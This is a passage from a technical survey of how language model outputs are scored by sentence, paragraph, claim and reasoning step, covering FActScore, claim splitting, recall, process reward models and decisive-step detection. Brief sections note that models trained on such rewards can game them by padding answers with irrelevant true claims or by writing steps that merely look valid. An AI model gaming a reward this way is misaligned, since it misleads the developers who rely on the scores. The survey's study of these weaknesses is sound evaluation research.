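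However, a judge asked only about the sentences in a translation can't penalise a sentence that the translator left out. Domhan and Zhu therefore prefer fine-tuning (further training) where possible. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three sizes, and its error counts and rankings then stayed reliable on long texts. The fine-tuned judge listed fewer errors than the other judges on segments and single documents, so a judge that lists more errors isn't necessarily better.

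All three models date from 2024, and newer judges may be more thorough. The study also didn't test whether judges catch faults that are visible only across a whole document, such as translating the same term in two ways. Those faults are the main reason to score whole documents.

### Paragraphs

Scoring by paragraph keeps together things that sentence scoring separates, such as a warning and its explanation, or a general statement and the "however" that limits it. As with negation, scoring each sentence with more of the surrounding text in view is often enough, but questions about the passage itself, such as whether its evidence supports its conclusion, require scoring the whole paragraph.

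A paragraph score also obscures individual errors. If one sentence in six is wrong, two judges may reasonably disagree about whether to call the paragraph mostly right or wrong. A rule that fails any paragraph with an error doesn't solve this, because it gives the same score to a paragraph with one slip and a paragraph that is wrong throughout.

Direct comparisons of paragraphs with sentences and whole answers seem to be rare. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, has judges score a generated paragraph against the original, with the paragraphs before and after it as context, but it doesn't score the same text at other levels. Domhan and Zhu's results suggest indirectly that even a paragraph may be too much to read at once for a judge that has to find every error. Their 507-token documents include the source text, so the translations were probably only a paragraph or two long, yet Sonnet's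 error lists were already less than a third of their full length.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence can also be too large a unit. "Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" is right about the year and the prizes but wrong about the city, which was Warsaw. Claim-level scoring handles this by checking each piece of information separately.

1. A person or a language model splits the text into claims that each contain one piece of information. Here they are the birthplace, the birth year, the two prizes and the shared prize.
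2. The same person or model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, a step called *decontextualisation*. "She shared the first with her husband" becomes "Marie Curie shared her first Nobel Prize with her husband."
3. A checker compares each claim with a trusted source and decides whether the source supports it.
4. An aggregation rule combines the results. Three of the four claims are correct, so the answer scores 75%.

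The same answer would score 50% if graded by sentence, because one of its two sentences contains an error. A strict judge of the whole answer would fail it.

This method became popular with Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$ and $C$ is the trusted source, the score of the answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

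where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over all the questions it agrees to answer.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the claims against Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search-based PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is a good argument against scoring whole sentences. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start, which a single score for the whole text would not have shown.

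The formula assumes that a source either clearly supports a claim or doesn't, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Even so, of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they examined, five were matters of opinion and three were annotation errors.

Counting irrelevant claims as failures, as the published score does, has a large effect on the results. Annotators marked 14.8% of PerplexityAI's output as irrelevant, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without irrelevant claims, PerplexityAI would have scored 64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1), or 85%, and ChatGPT 65%. These higher figures are probably better for measuring how often the systems state falsehoods, but a reader who wants useful biographies may prefer the published ones.

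Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It estimated a model's average score with an error below 2%. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so this low error is weaker evidence that the verdict on any single claim is reliable.

### How splitting changes the meaning

If the split changes what a sentence means, even a perfect checker will give the wrong result. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a rule that customers get a full refund if they cancel within one week. Suppose a chatbot states this rule correctly and adds, also correctly, that customers do not have to give a reason.

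| The chatbot's sentence | Faithful claim | Faulty claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers get a full refund if they cancel within one week." | Customers who cancel within one week get a full refund. | Customers get a full refund. |
| "They do not have to give a reason." | Customers who cancel within one week do not have to give a reason. | Customers who cancel within one week have to give a reason. |

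The checker compares the faulty claims with the company's policy and correctly rejects both. If the answer also contains eight true claims, its score falls from 100% to 80% even though the chatbot made no mistake.

Faulty splits can also hide errors. If the chatbot had wrongly promised a refund to anyone who cancels within a year, a split that kept only "Some customers get a full refund" would have turned a false sentence into a true claim.

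Rewriting claims to stand alone introduces errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) found that the most common unfaithful claims contained outside knowledge or invalid inferences. In one case, the text mentioned the Curiosity rover and the extracted claim attributed it to NASA. That is true, but the answer didn't say so and shouldn't get credit for it. In another case, the model misread what "these technologies" referred to. *DecMetrics* (2025) questions whether the rewriting is worth the risk, since a checker with the right evidence can often work out who "he" refers to.

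A system can also split a text too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes one that treated some multipart statements as single claims and accepted them on evidence for only part of each statement.

Faulty splits seem to be fairly rare, but a long answer can still contain some because it is split into many claims. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether extracted claims followed from the original text. For biographies, over 99% did with all three splitting methods. For answers about harder subjects such as virology and business, 96–97% did with VeriScore, which writes claims as full sentences, and 91–93% did with RefChecker, which reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object. VeriScore extracted about 53 claims per answer on these harder subjects, so around two claims in a typical answer did not follow from the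 text.

The true rate may be higher, because the judging instructions let a claim omit a date or place. For example, "Alice played for Team B" counted as a faithful version of "Alice played for Team B in 2008". If the year is wrong, checking the shortened claim won't catch the error.

Whether faulty splits matter depends on what the score is for. *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them by hand changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, but the average change over all 120 was only 0.006. That is probably too small to matter to an evaluator comparing two models. But faulty splits do matter if users are shown a list of false claims, because the list would include claims that the answer never made.

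Liu and colleagues' method, TriQua, keeps conditions attached to the claim but scores them separately. For example, VeriScore treats the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. TriQua separates it into a main statement about the population and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3.

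On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average with the largest Qwen model, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for RefChecker. The improvement is small, and the comparison favours methods that count small units because the human scores were also shares of small claims.

### When splitting helps the checker

Splitting a claim and checking each part separately should make false parts easier to find, because a checker judging the whole claim can overlook them among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker can accept a false claim because strong evidence for two parts outweighs evidence against a third.

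In practice, splitting claims before checking them does not consistently help. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. With the largest Qwen model, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen model, checking whole claims beat TriQua by four points.

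A claim fails if any of its parts fails. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of true parts and its errors are independent, it accepts only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of true claims with four parts. Liu and colleagues found that TriQua rejected too many claims that the evidence supported, although some of these apparent mistakes came from flawed labels.

The evidence also has to match the parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims raised F1 by about six points on one dataset when each part had its own evidence. When every part got the evidence for the whole claim, F1 showed almost no gain, and on another dataset it fell by nearly seven points. As a compromise, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the parts to find evidence and then judging that evidence against the full claim. Checking the full claim would reveal when a passage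 supports "Customers get a full refund" but doesn't mention the one-week limit.

So there is little reason to split a short claim when the evidence is already available. There is more reason to split a biography with 35 claims, because no single passage is likely to cover them all.

### Claims compared with sentences

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares claims and sentences as units for detecting false statements without consulting outside sources. Its methods check whether a model's statements stay consistent across repeated answers to the same question. A fact the model has learned should reappear, whereas an invented detail is likely to change.

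The researchers asked five models 500 questions about people and 400 about science and geography, and generated ten further answers to each question. They split the original answers into sentences with ordinary software and into claims with a language model. The simplest scorer gives unit $s$ the score

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \Rightarrow s)$$

where $m$ is the number of further answers and $p(y_j \Rightarrow s)$ is the probability, according to a small language model, that answer $y_j$ implies $s$. If nearly all ten answers say that Curie was born in Warsaw, that claim gets a score near 1. For labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each unit with Wikipedia.

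The table shows the AUROC of the best type of scorer at each level.

| Model | People, claims | People, sentences | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.800 | 0.678 | 0.673 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.759 | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.718 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.652 | 0.704 | 0.633 |
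| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.626 |

Scoring claims gave a higher AUROC than scoring sentences in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.12, but the two AUROCs were computed on different items. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about people, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were, since one false claim can make a sentence false. Bouchard and colleagues also removed subjective claims but kept subjective sentences. A sentence with four true claims and one false one is hard for any scorer to judge, and splitting the text into claims removes such cases. A fairer comparison would have combined the claim scores within each sentence and tested both methods on the sentence labels.

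Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the unit scores to predict how accurate each whole answer was. On the questions about people, the simple scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56–0.73 with the actual grades when it used claims and 0.25–0.50 when it used sentences. BERTScore, which compares whole answers by the similarity of their words in context, reached 0.54–0.67 and beat every sentence-based method for all five models. So smaller units aren't automatically better. The ranking of methods was less stable on the science and geography questions.

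Using the lowest unit score instead of the mean reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, which is unsurprising when the goal is to predict the share of correct claims. An operator who wants to catch any false claim might still prefer the lowest score.

One family of methods worked better with sentences than with claims in seven of ten comparisons. These methods turn each unit into a question, ask the model that question several times and check whether the answers agree. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian and a writer, so the model can give several different correct answers. The full sentence lists her professions together, so a question based on it has one complete answer. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that units between a claim and a sentence may work better than either, but they didn't test any.

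Claim scores are also useful for editing. When the researchers dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about people, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. A language model can then write a new answer from the remaining claims, though readers won't know which claims were dropped.

### Losing information but gaining accuracy

A list of claims contains no more information than the text it came from, and usually less. It may lose the order of the argument, the emphasis and words such as "therefore". Xu and colleagues, whose comparison of automatic metrics appeared in the first section, express this with *mutual information*, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. Let $X$ be the text to score, $Y$ a reference text for the same task and $\sigma$ the operation that splits $X$ into claims. Then

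$$I(\sigma(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. It holds for any way of processing $X$ that has no other access to information about $Y$. (A splitter that adds facts from memory, as in the NASA example, may break this condition.)

The inequality applies to the information in the text, not to how much of it a judge picks up, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from splitting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full report contains 10 units of useful information and its list of short claims contains 9. If a judge picks up 60% of the information in the report but 80% of that in the list, it gets 6 units from the report and 7.2 from the list. Xu and colleagues argue that this can happen because language models reason more reliably about single facts than about long passages.

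In one metric, a language model judges whether a candidate text matches the reference for its own task better than a reference for an unrelated task. One version compares whole texts, and another splits the references into claims and checks whether the candidate supports each one. Switching from whole texts to claims raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.04 to 0.47 on one set of peer reviews, from 0.14 to 0.21 on summaries and from 0.11 to 0.23 on medical answers, but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.20 on a second set of peer reviews.

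The claim-based version was also much better at detecting when a text had lost content. In 37 tests, the researchers damaged the texts, for example by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether the score dropped. The whole-text version failed 15 tests and the claim-based version failed three.

For two metrics based on a different measure of information, splitting the text into claims raised the correlation on two datasets and lowered it on the other two, so the gain depends on how the metric uses the claims. Ordinary LLM judges, which read whole texts, still agreed best with the human ratings.

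### Short answers, padded answers and recall

The share of correct claims, also called *precision*, has an obvious weakness. A model can score 100% by making one safe claim and stopping. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and left *recall*, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, to later work. The usual way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

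There are two common ways to measure recall. One compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain. The other, used in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), needs no such list. It divides the number of correct claims by a target number $K$ and caps the result at 100%.

Suppose we have a list of ten facts that a good answer should contain, and $K$ is also ten. A full answer makes ten claims, eight of them correct and on the list. A short answer makes one correct claim from the list. A padded answer repeats the full one and adds ten claims that are true but irrelevant.

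| Answer | Precision | Recall from the list | F1 from the list | F1 with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Short | 100% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Padded | 90% | 80% | 85% | 95% |

Precision alone ranks the short answer first. Adding either kind of recall moves it to last place and puts the padded answer first. Measuring recall against a target number favours padding more, because irrelevant claims count towards the target. To discourage padding, the evaluator has to count irrelevant claims as failures, as FActScore did. The padded answer's precision then falls to 8/20, or 40%, and its list-based F1 falls to 53%.

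A list of expected facts is hard to produce and to use. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that an answer may cover a fact through several claims together, and 20 claims can form about a million combinations. Facts also differ in importance. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract facts from retrieved documents and have a judge rate how relevant each one is to the question and how central it is to the topic. If fact $f_k$ has importance $w_k$, the weighted recall is

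$$R_w = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer covers } f_k]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Missing a scientist's main discovery then costs more than missing the name of her school.

With equal weights, Jafari and colleagues found lower recall than precision for all six models on biographies and on a set of general writing tasks. On LongFact, a set of detailed factual questions, three of the six had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the most claims on LongFact, about eight for every expected fact, and had the highest recall (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o mini made fewer claims but had nearly the same recall (42.6%) and the highest precision (38.6%), so recall doesn't depend only on the number of claims a model makes.

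Their precision figures for biographies were below 15%, far lower than the scores in Min and colleagues' study. Most of the failed claims lacked support in the retrieved documents, and a minority contradicted them. A precision score therefore also depends on how much evidence the checker has, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

These weaknesses matter more when developers use the score as a *reward*, the number that training pushes a model to increase. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward with three parts:

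$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}]$$

Here $F$ is the number of correct claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of the second and third parts. The second part rewards detail, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that such added terms keep a model from learning to give very short answers. But in the example above, padding raises the first part from 8/11 (0.73) to 18/21 (0.86) and the logarithm from 2.2 to 2.9, so only the judge's preference can count against it.

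*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produces them. One method's reward rose with the number of such claims because its factuality part outweighed its relevance part. Another method's reward favoured short answers.

### Scoring fragments by what they do

Scoring individual claims works for factual accuracy, but a developer may also want to know whether a story is tense or an advertisement creative, which can't be checked against a reference source. Kim and colleagues built Evalet for such questions. A language model reads the whole output, picks out the fragments that matter for a given criterion and labels what each fragment does, which they call its *function*. It then rates each function as good or bad for that criterion.

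A fragment can have several functions. In the explanation of T cells, the tiny guns count as personification, which helps engagement, and also as war imagery, which is bad for age appropriateness. Evalet also groups similar functions from many outputs, so "microscopic guns" in one answer and "armored tanks" in another appear together even though they share no words. A developer can then see that the model keeps using war imagery.

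Kim and colleagues compared Evalet's method with an ordinary judge that first gives a score from 1 to 5 and then picks out the relevant fragments. On texts in which people had marked errors, Evalet's method found 90% of the marked sentences and the ordinary judge found 84%, with almost the same precision (61% and 62%). On pairs of answers, Evalet's method agreed with people's choice of the better one 80% of the time and the ordinary judge 76%. Some of that gain may come from a finer scale, because the ordinary judge sometimes gave two bad answers the same low score. On difficult chat questions, agreement fell to 56% and 53%, not much better than guessing.

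In a study with ten practitioners, people using Evalet found 48% more cases in which the judge's ratings were inconsistent or differed from their own. The sample is small, but the result is useful because a judge's mistakes are hard to spot from a single score.

Evalet scores an output by the share of its functions that are good, so it has the same weakness as the share of correct claims. A serious fault counts no more than a slightly awkward phrase, and the level of detail or the structure of the whole answer may not count at all. The method can also misjudge a fragment. When a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, it flagged several sentences of the answer as harmful, even though the judge had the question in its prompt.

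## Scoring the steps of a chain of reasoning

Suppose someone asks a model what a £50 coat costs after 20% off and then 10% off the reduced price. The model reasons in four steps and gives the right answer, £36.

1. 20% of £50 is £10, so the first discount brings the price to £40.
2. The discounts add up to 30%, so the coat costs £35.
3. Wait, the second discount applies to £40, not to £50.
4. 10% of £40 is £4, so the coat costs £36.

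*Outcome scoring* gives the whole solution one score based on its final answer, so this solution gets full marks despite the mistake in step 2. *Step scoring*, also called process scoring, gives each step its own score. Outcome scoring takes little work when a program can check the answer, but a proof has no short answer to check. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also points out that, in training, a single score penalises the correct steps in failed solutions and rewards the wrong steps in successful ones.

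Researchers have defined a good reasoning step in two ways. In the first, a person or an LLM judge decides whether the step is valid. In the second, a model finishes the solution many times from that step, and the step's score depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. An invalid step could still score well by the second definition, because a decent model will often notice the mistake and fix it.

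### Labels from people and labels from reruns

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to maths problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The OpenAI team then trained a *process reward model*, which takes a problem and its solution and estimates the probability that each step is correct. They scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities.

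To test their process reward model, Lightman and colleagues had a generator write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. Its picks were right on 78% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the comparison was uneven. They therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of the annotators, and the models trained on step labels still did better.

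Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer and had a model finish each solution $N = 8$ times from every step. If $c$ of the reruns reach the correct answer, the two possible labels are

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0\end{cases}$$

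They trained on the hard labels and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Using the resulting model as a training reward raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An outcome reward raised it to 81.8%.

The hard label is lenient because one successful rerun is enough to mark a step as good. If each rerun from a step has only a 10% chance of success, the step still has a $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, chance of being marked good after eight reruns.

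Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. The labels agreed on only 61–67% of steps, depending on which of seven models did the reruns. Reruns overrate wrong steps that the model later corrects and underrate correct steps when the model later fails for another reason. Neither more reruns nor a stronger model solved the problem. This is unsurprising, since a step's validity doesn't depend on which model does the reruns, but the success rate does.

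Labels can also come from inside a model. Some language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) score a step higher when the router assigns more probability to its chosen experts and varies less within the step. They trained a process reward model to predict these scores, then had other models rewrite their solutions from the lowest-scoring step onwards. Their reward model matched or beat two other automatically labelled ones in all 30 comparisons, by about 1.5 points on average. But the score is a kind of confidence, and a model can be confident about a wrong step. Deng and colleagues checked the score against existing process reward models, so its agreement with human judgement is less certain.

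### Valid, useful and decisive steps

Two quantities from reinforcement learning help to separate the things that a step score might measure. Let $s_t$ be the problem plus all the steps before step $t$, and let $a_t$ be step $t$ itself. Let $r$ be 1 if the completed solution meets some condition, such as having the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The *value* of a prefix is the chance of meeting the condition from there:

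$$V(s_t) = P(r = 1 \mid s_t)$$

The *advantage* of a step is the change it makes to that chance:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t \text{ followed by } a_t) - V(s_t)$$

The table applies both to the coat problem, with invented numbers.

| Step | Valid? | Chance of £36 before | Chance of £36 after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first discount leaves £40 | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 2. The discounts add up to 30% | no | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
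| 3. The second discount applies to £40 | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 | +0.38 |
| 4. 10% of £40 is £4 | yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is *useful* if it raises the chance of a correct answer, and *decisive* if it greatly changes the chance of the answer the model actually gave. Step 1 is valid and the calculation needs it, but its advantage is zero because the model would almost certainly have worked out the same thing anyway. Step 2 is invalid, but it would get a hard label of "good" from eight reruns more than 99.9% of the time.

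Step 3 is both useful and decisive. Step 2 greatly lowers the chance of £36, so it is decisive but not useful. If the model had stopped at £35, step 2 would still have been decisive, but it would have raised the chance of the model's answer while lowering the chance of the correct one.

The literature often conflates these properties. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward model as one that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct". The soft label from Wang and colleagues is a value, not an advantage, so it favors steps in easy problems. Restating an easy question might leave the success rate at 0.95, while a breakthrough on a hard one might raise it from 0.05 to 0.30. The soft label would score the restatement 0.95 and the breakthrough only 0.30.

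A step can also be useful to another model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 reasoning models, but its reasoning ranked second to last at helping the small models. Scores from open reward models didn't track this usefulness either.

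### Step-error benchmarks in 2026

Most process reward models are tested on ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of maths solutions in which people marked the first error. The scorer must identify the first wrong step or mark the whole solution correct. Unlike the F1 in earlier sections, the ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on fully correct ones, which penalises scorers that approve everything. On olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 94% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 31% of the incorrect ones, so its F1 was 47.

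*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems, most of them proofs or other open-ended problems. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps. The table combines the Hard2Verify results with ProcessBench scores from Xie and colleagues and from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

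| Scorer | Type | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | process reward model | 31.5 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general model | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | general model | 61.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | process reward model | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| GPRM-14B | process reward model | 75.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| o1-mini | general reasoning model | 87.9 | – |
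| GPT-5 | general reasoning model | – | 69.7 |

Specialised reward models have improved considerably since Math-Shepherd, but o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, still beats the ones in this table. A high ProcessBench score is also weak evidence of performance on harder proofs, where the best specialised model's F1 fell by more than half. Pandit and colleagues found that weak scorers failed because they marked almost every step as correct. GPT-5 did much better, although some of the solutions it graded were its own. Newer general models probably do better still, so a reward model's lead over GPT-4o is no longer a strong reason to choose it.

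Process reward models are also risky as training rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained on their scores can exploit systematic errors in those scores without reasoning any better. For example, if steps that merely look valid earned high scores, the model would learn to write such steps.

### Two similar checks with very different effects

None of these benchmarks tests whether a scorer can find the decisive steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rerunning a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counting how often it reached its original final answer. The paper calls the change in this rate a step's *self-advantage*.

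In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model makes two checks that sound equally important, but only one changes the chance that it reaches its final answer. In one check, the model suggests that it may have made an error in the problem setup and decides to check again, which leaves the chance unchanged. In the other, it suspects "the coordinate assignment for point A" and finds a wrong sign there, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%.

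The main data came from three small Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each wrote ten solutions to each of 180 maths problems with thinking mode off, and the smallest also solved some of the problems with it on. Du and colleagues counted a step as *consequential*, their term for decisive, if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of those the smallest model wrote with thinking off.

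Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and larger model size help mostly by making success likely from the start, rather than by rescuing more solutions partway through. With thinking on, the smallest model stayed more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its solutions, compared with 24% with thinking off.

A hint in the prompt can also make the reasoning unnecessary. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of the smallest model's responses contained a decisive step, but only 15% did when the prompt mentioned an expert's opinion.

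Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the decisive steps from the text alone. Some were prompted judges, and others were *critics* trained on rerun results from other solutions. The team measured performance with PR-AUC, which is high when the decisive steps rank near the top. Guessing scores about 0.02. Because the labels are noisy, even importance estimates from half of the reruns scored only about 0.6 against labels from the other half.

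The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on problems from the benchmarks used to train the critics and 0.080 on a separate competition. Larger judges did better, and the smallest was no better than chance. The next table shows the critics' results on held-out solutions from the training benchmarks.

| Measure | Incorrect solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
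| Approximate ceiling for PR-AUC | 0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Truly decisive steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Approximate ceiling for the top 0.5% | 61% | 72% |

Training helped the critics mostly on incorrect solutions. They may simply have learned to pick the step that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise and is often the decisive step in an incorrect solution. On correct solutions, most of the critics' top picks were steps that made no difference.

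Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the text only partly reveals which steps matter. The critics barely improved with size, which supports this reading. But the judges did improve with size, and none had more than 32 billion parameters, so a much stronger judge might better predict where a small model is likely to go wrong. The finding is also about the importance of steps rather than their validity, so a judge that can't find decisive steps may still be good at finding errors.

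### How noisy 50 reruns are

Fifty reruns per step sounds like a lot, but it isn't enough to measure a change of 0.1. If the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of a rate from $n$ reruns is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near one half, with 50 reruns, this is 0.07. An advantage is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

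This standard error equals the 0.1 threshold for a consequential step, so a step with no effect would appear to change the rate by more than 0.1 about a third of the time. The jump from 52% to 94% is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but smaller changes could be. A difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28, for the usual 5% significance test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.1 that often would take 392 reruns per step. With the eight reruns that Wang and colleagues used, the standard error of a difference is 0.25.

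Testing every step separately also produces many false alarms. In a 200-step solution where nothing changes, testing at the 5% significance level would flag about ten steps. Stricter tests avoid this but miss most real changes.

Du and colleagues instead look at the whole series of success rates. They assume that the true rate stays constant for a while and then jumps, and they look for the jumps in three stages:

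1. A program divides the series into stretches with a constant rate. Each extra boundary carries a penalty, set so that at most 2% of simulated series without any change get a boundary.
2. The program pools all the reruns on each side of a boundary and keeps the boundary only if the jump exceeds 0.1 with at least 95% probability.
3. It discards the boundary if the jump could plausibly belong to more than one step.

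This works because it pools reruns across steps. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 reruns, so the difference between two such stretches has a standard error of 0.02 when the proportions are near one half. A jump of 0.1 is then five standard errors instead of one. Averaging neighbouring token scores helps much less because their errors are correlated, whereas each rerun is a separate random draw.

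Du and colleagues checked the method by splitting the reruns into two halves. When the method selected steps using one half, 97–99% of them passed the same test on the other half, compared with 10–36% of the steps selected by separate tests.

The method's weak point is that it assumes the rate changes in sudden jumps. When the researchers simulated a rate that climbed steadily over five steps, the method credited a single step in 81% of cases. Similar patterns appeared in 4–13% of the real series, most often in the thinking model's. The method also ignores changes that last for only one step. A solution of 100 steps needs 5,000 reruns, so the method is better suited to research and to testing less compute-intensive scorers than to everyday scoring.

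### Where to cut the steps

Researchers split chains of reasoning in different ways. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on a new line, Du and colleagues split at blank lines, and Roytburg and colleagues split at sentence boundaries. *BRIAR* (2026) divides each solution into eight segments of equal length, wherever the cuts fall.

The choice changes the scores even if the text stays the same. The value after one step is the value before the next, so the advantages of all $T$ steps add up to the total change:

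$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t) = V(\text{complete reasoning}) - V(\text{problem alone})$$

For the coat, the sum is 0 − 0.35 + 0.38 + 0.01 = 0.04, the difference between 0.99 and 0.95. If a program merged steps 2 and 3, the combined step would have an advantage of 0.03, which hides both the mistake and the correction. Splitting the text too finely can also hide a decisive paragraph. If a paragraph raises the chance by 0.30 but each of its five sentences contributes 0.06, none of them passes the threshold of 0.1.

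How a solution is cut into steps can also change its combined score. Suppose a reward model gives 0.99 to every step that looks fine. The product of the scores is 0.82 if the solution is cut into 20 steps and 0.37 if it is cut into 100, while the minimum and mean are 0.99 either way. The product can still be the right rule for proofs, because one false step makes a proof invalid. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) uses the same numbers to warn about averages, noting that with 99% accuracy per step, 99 of 100 steps will be correct on average, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37%. In the data from Pandit and colleagues, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

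### Errors that show up later

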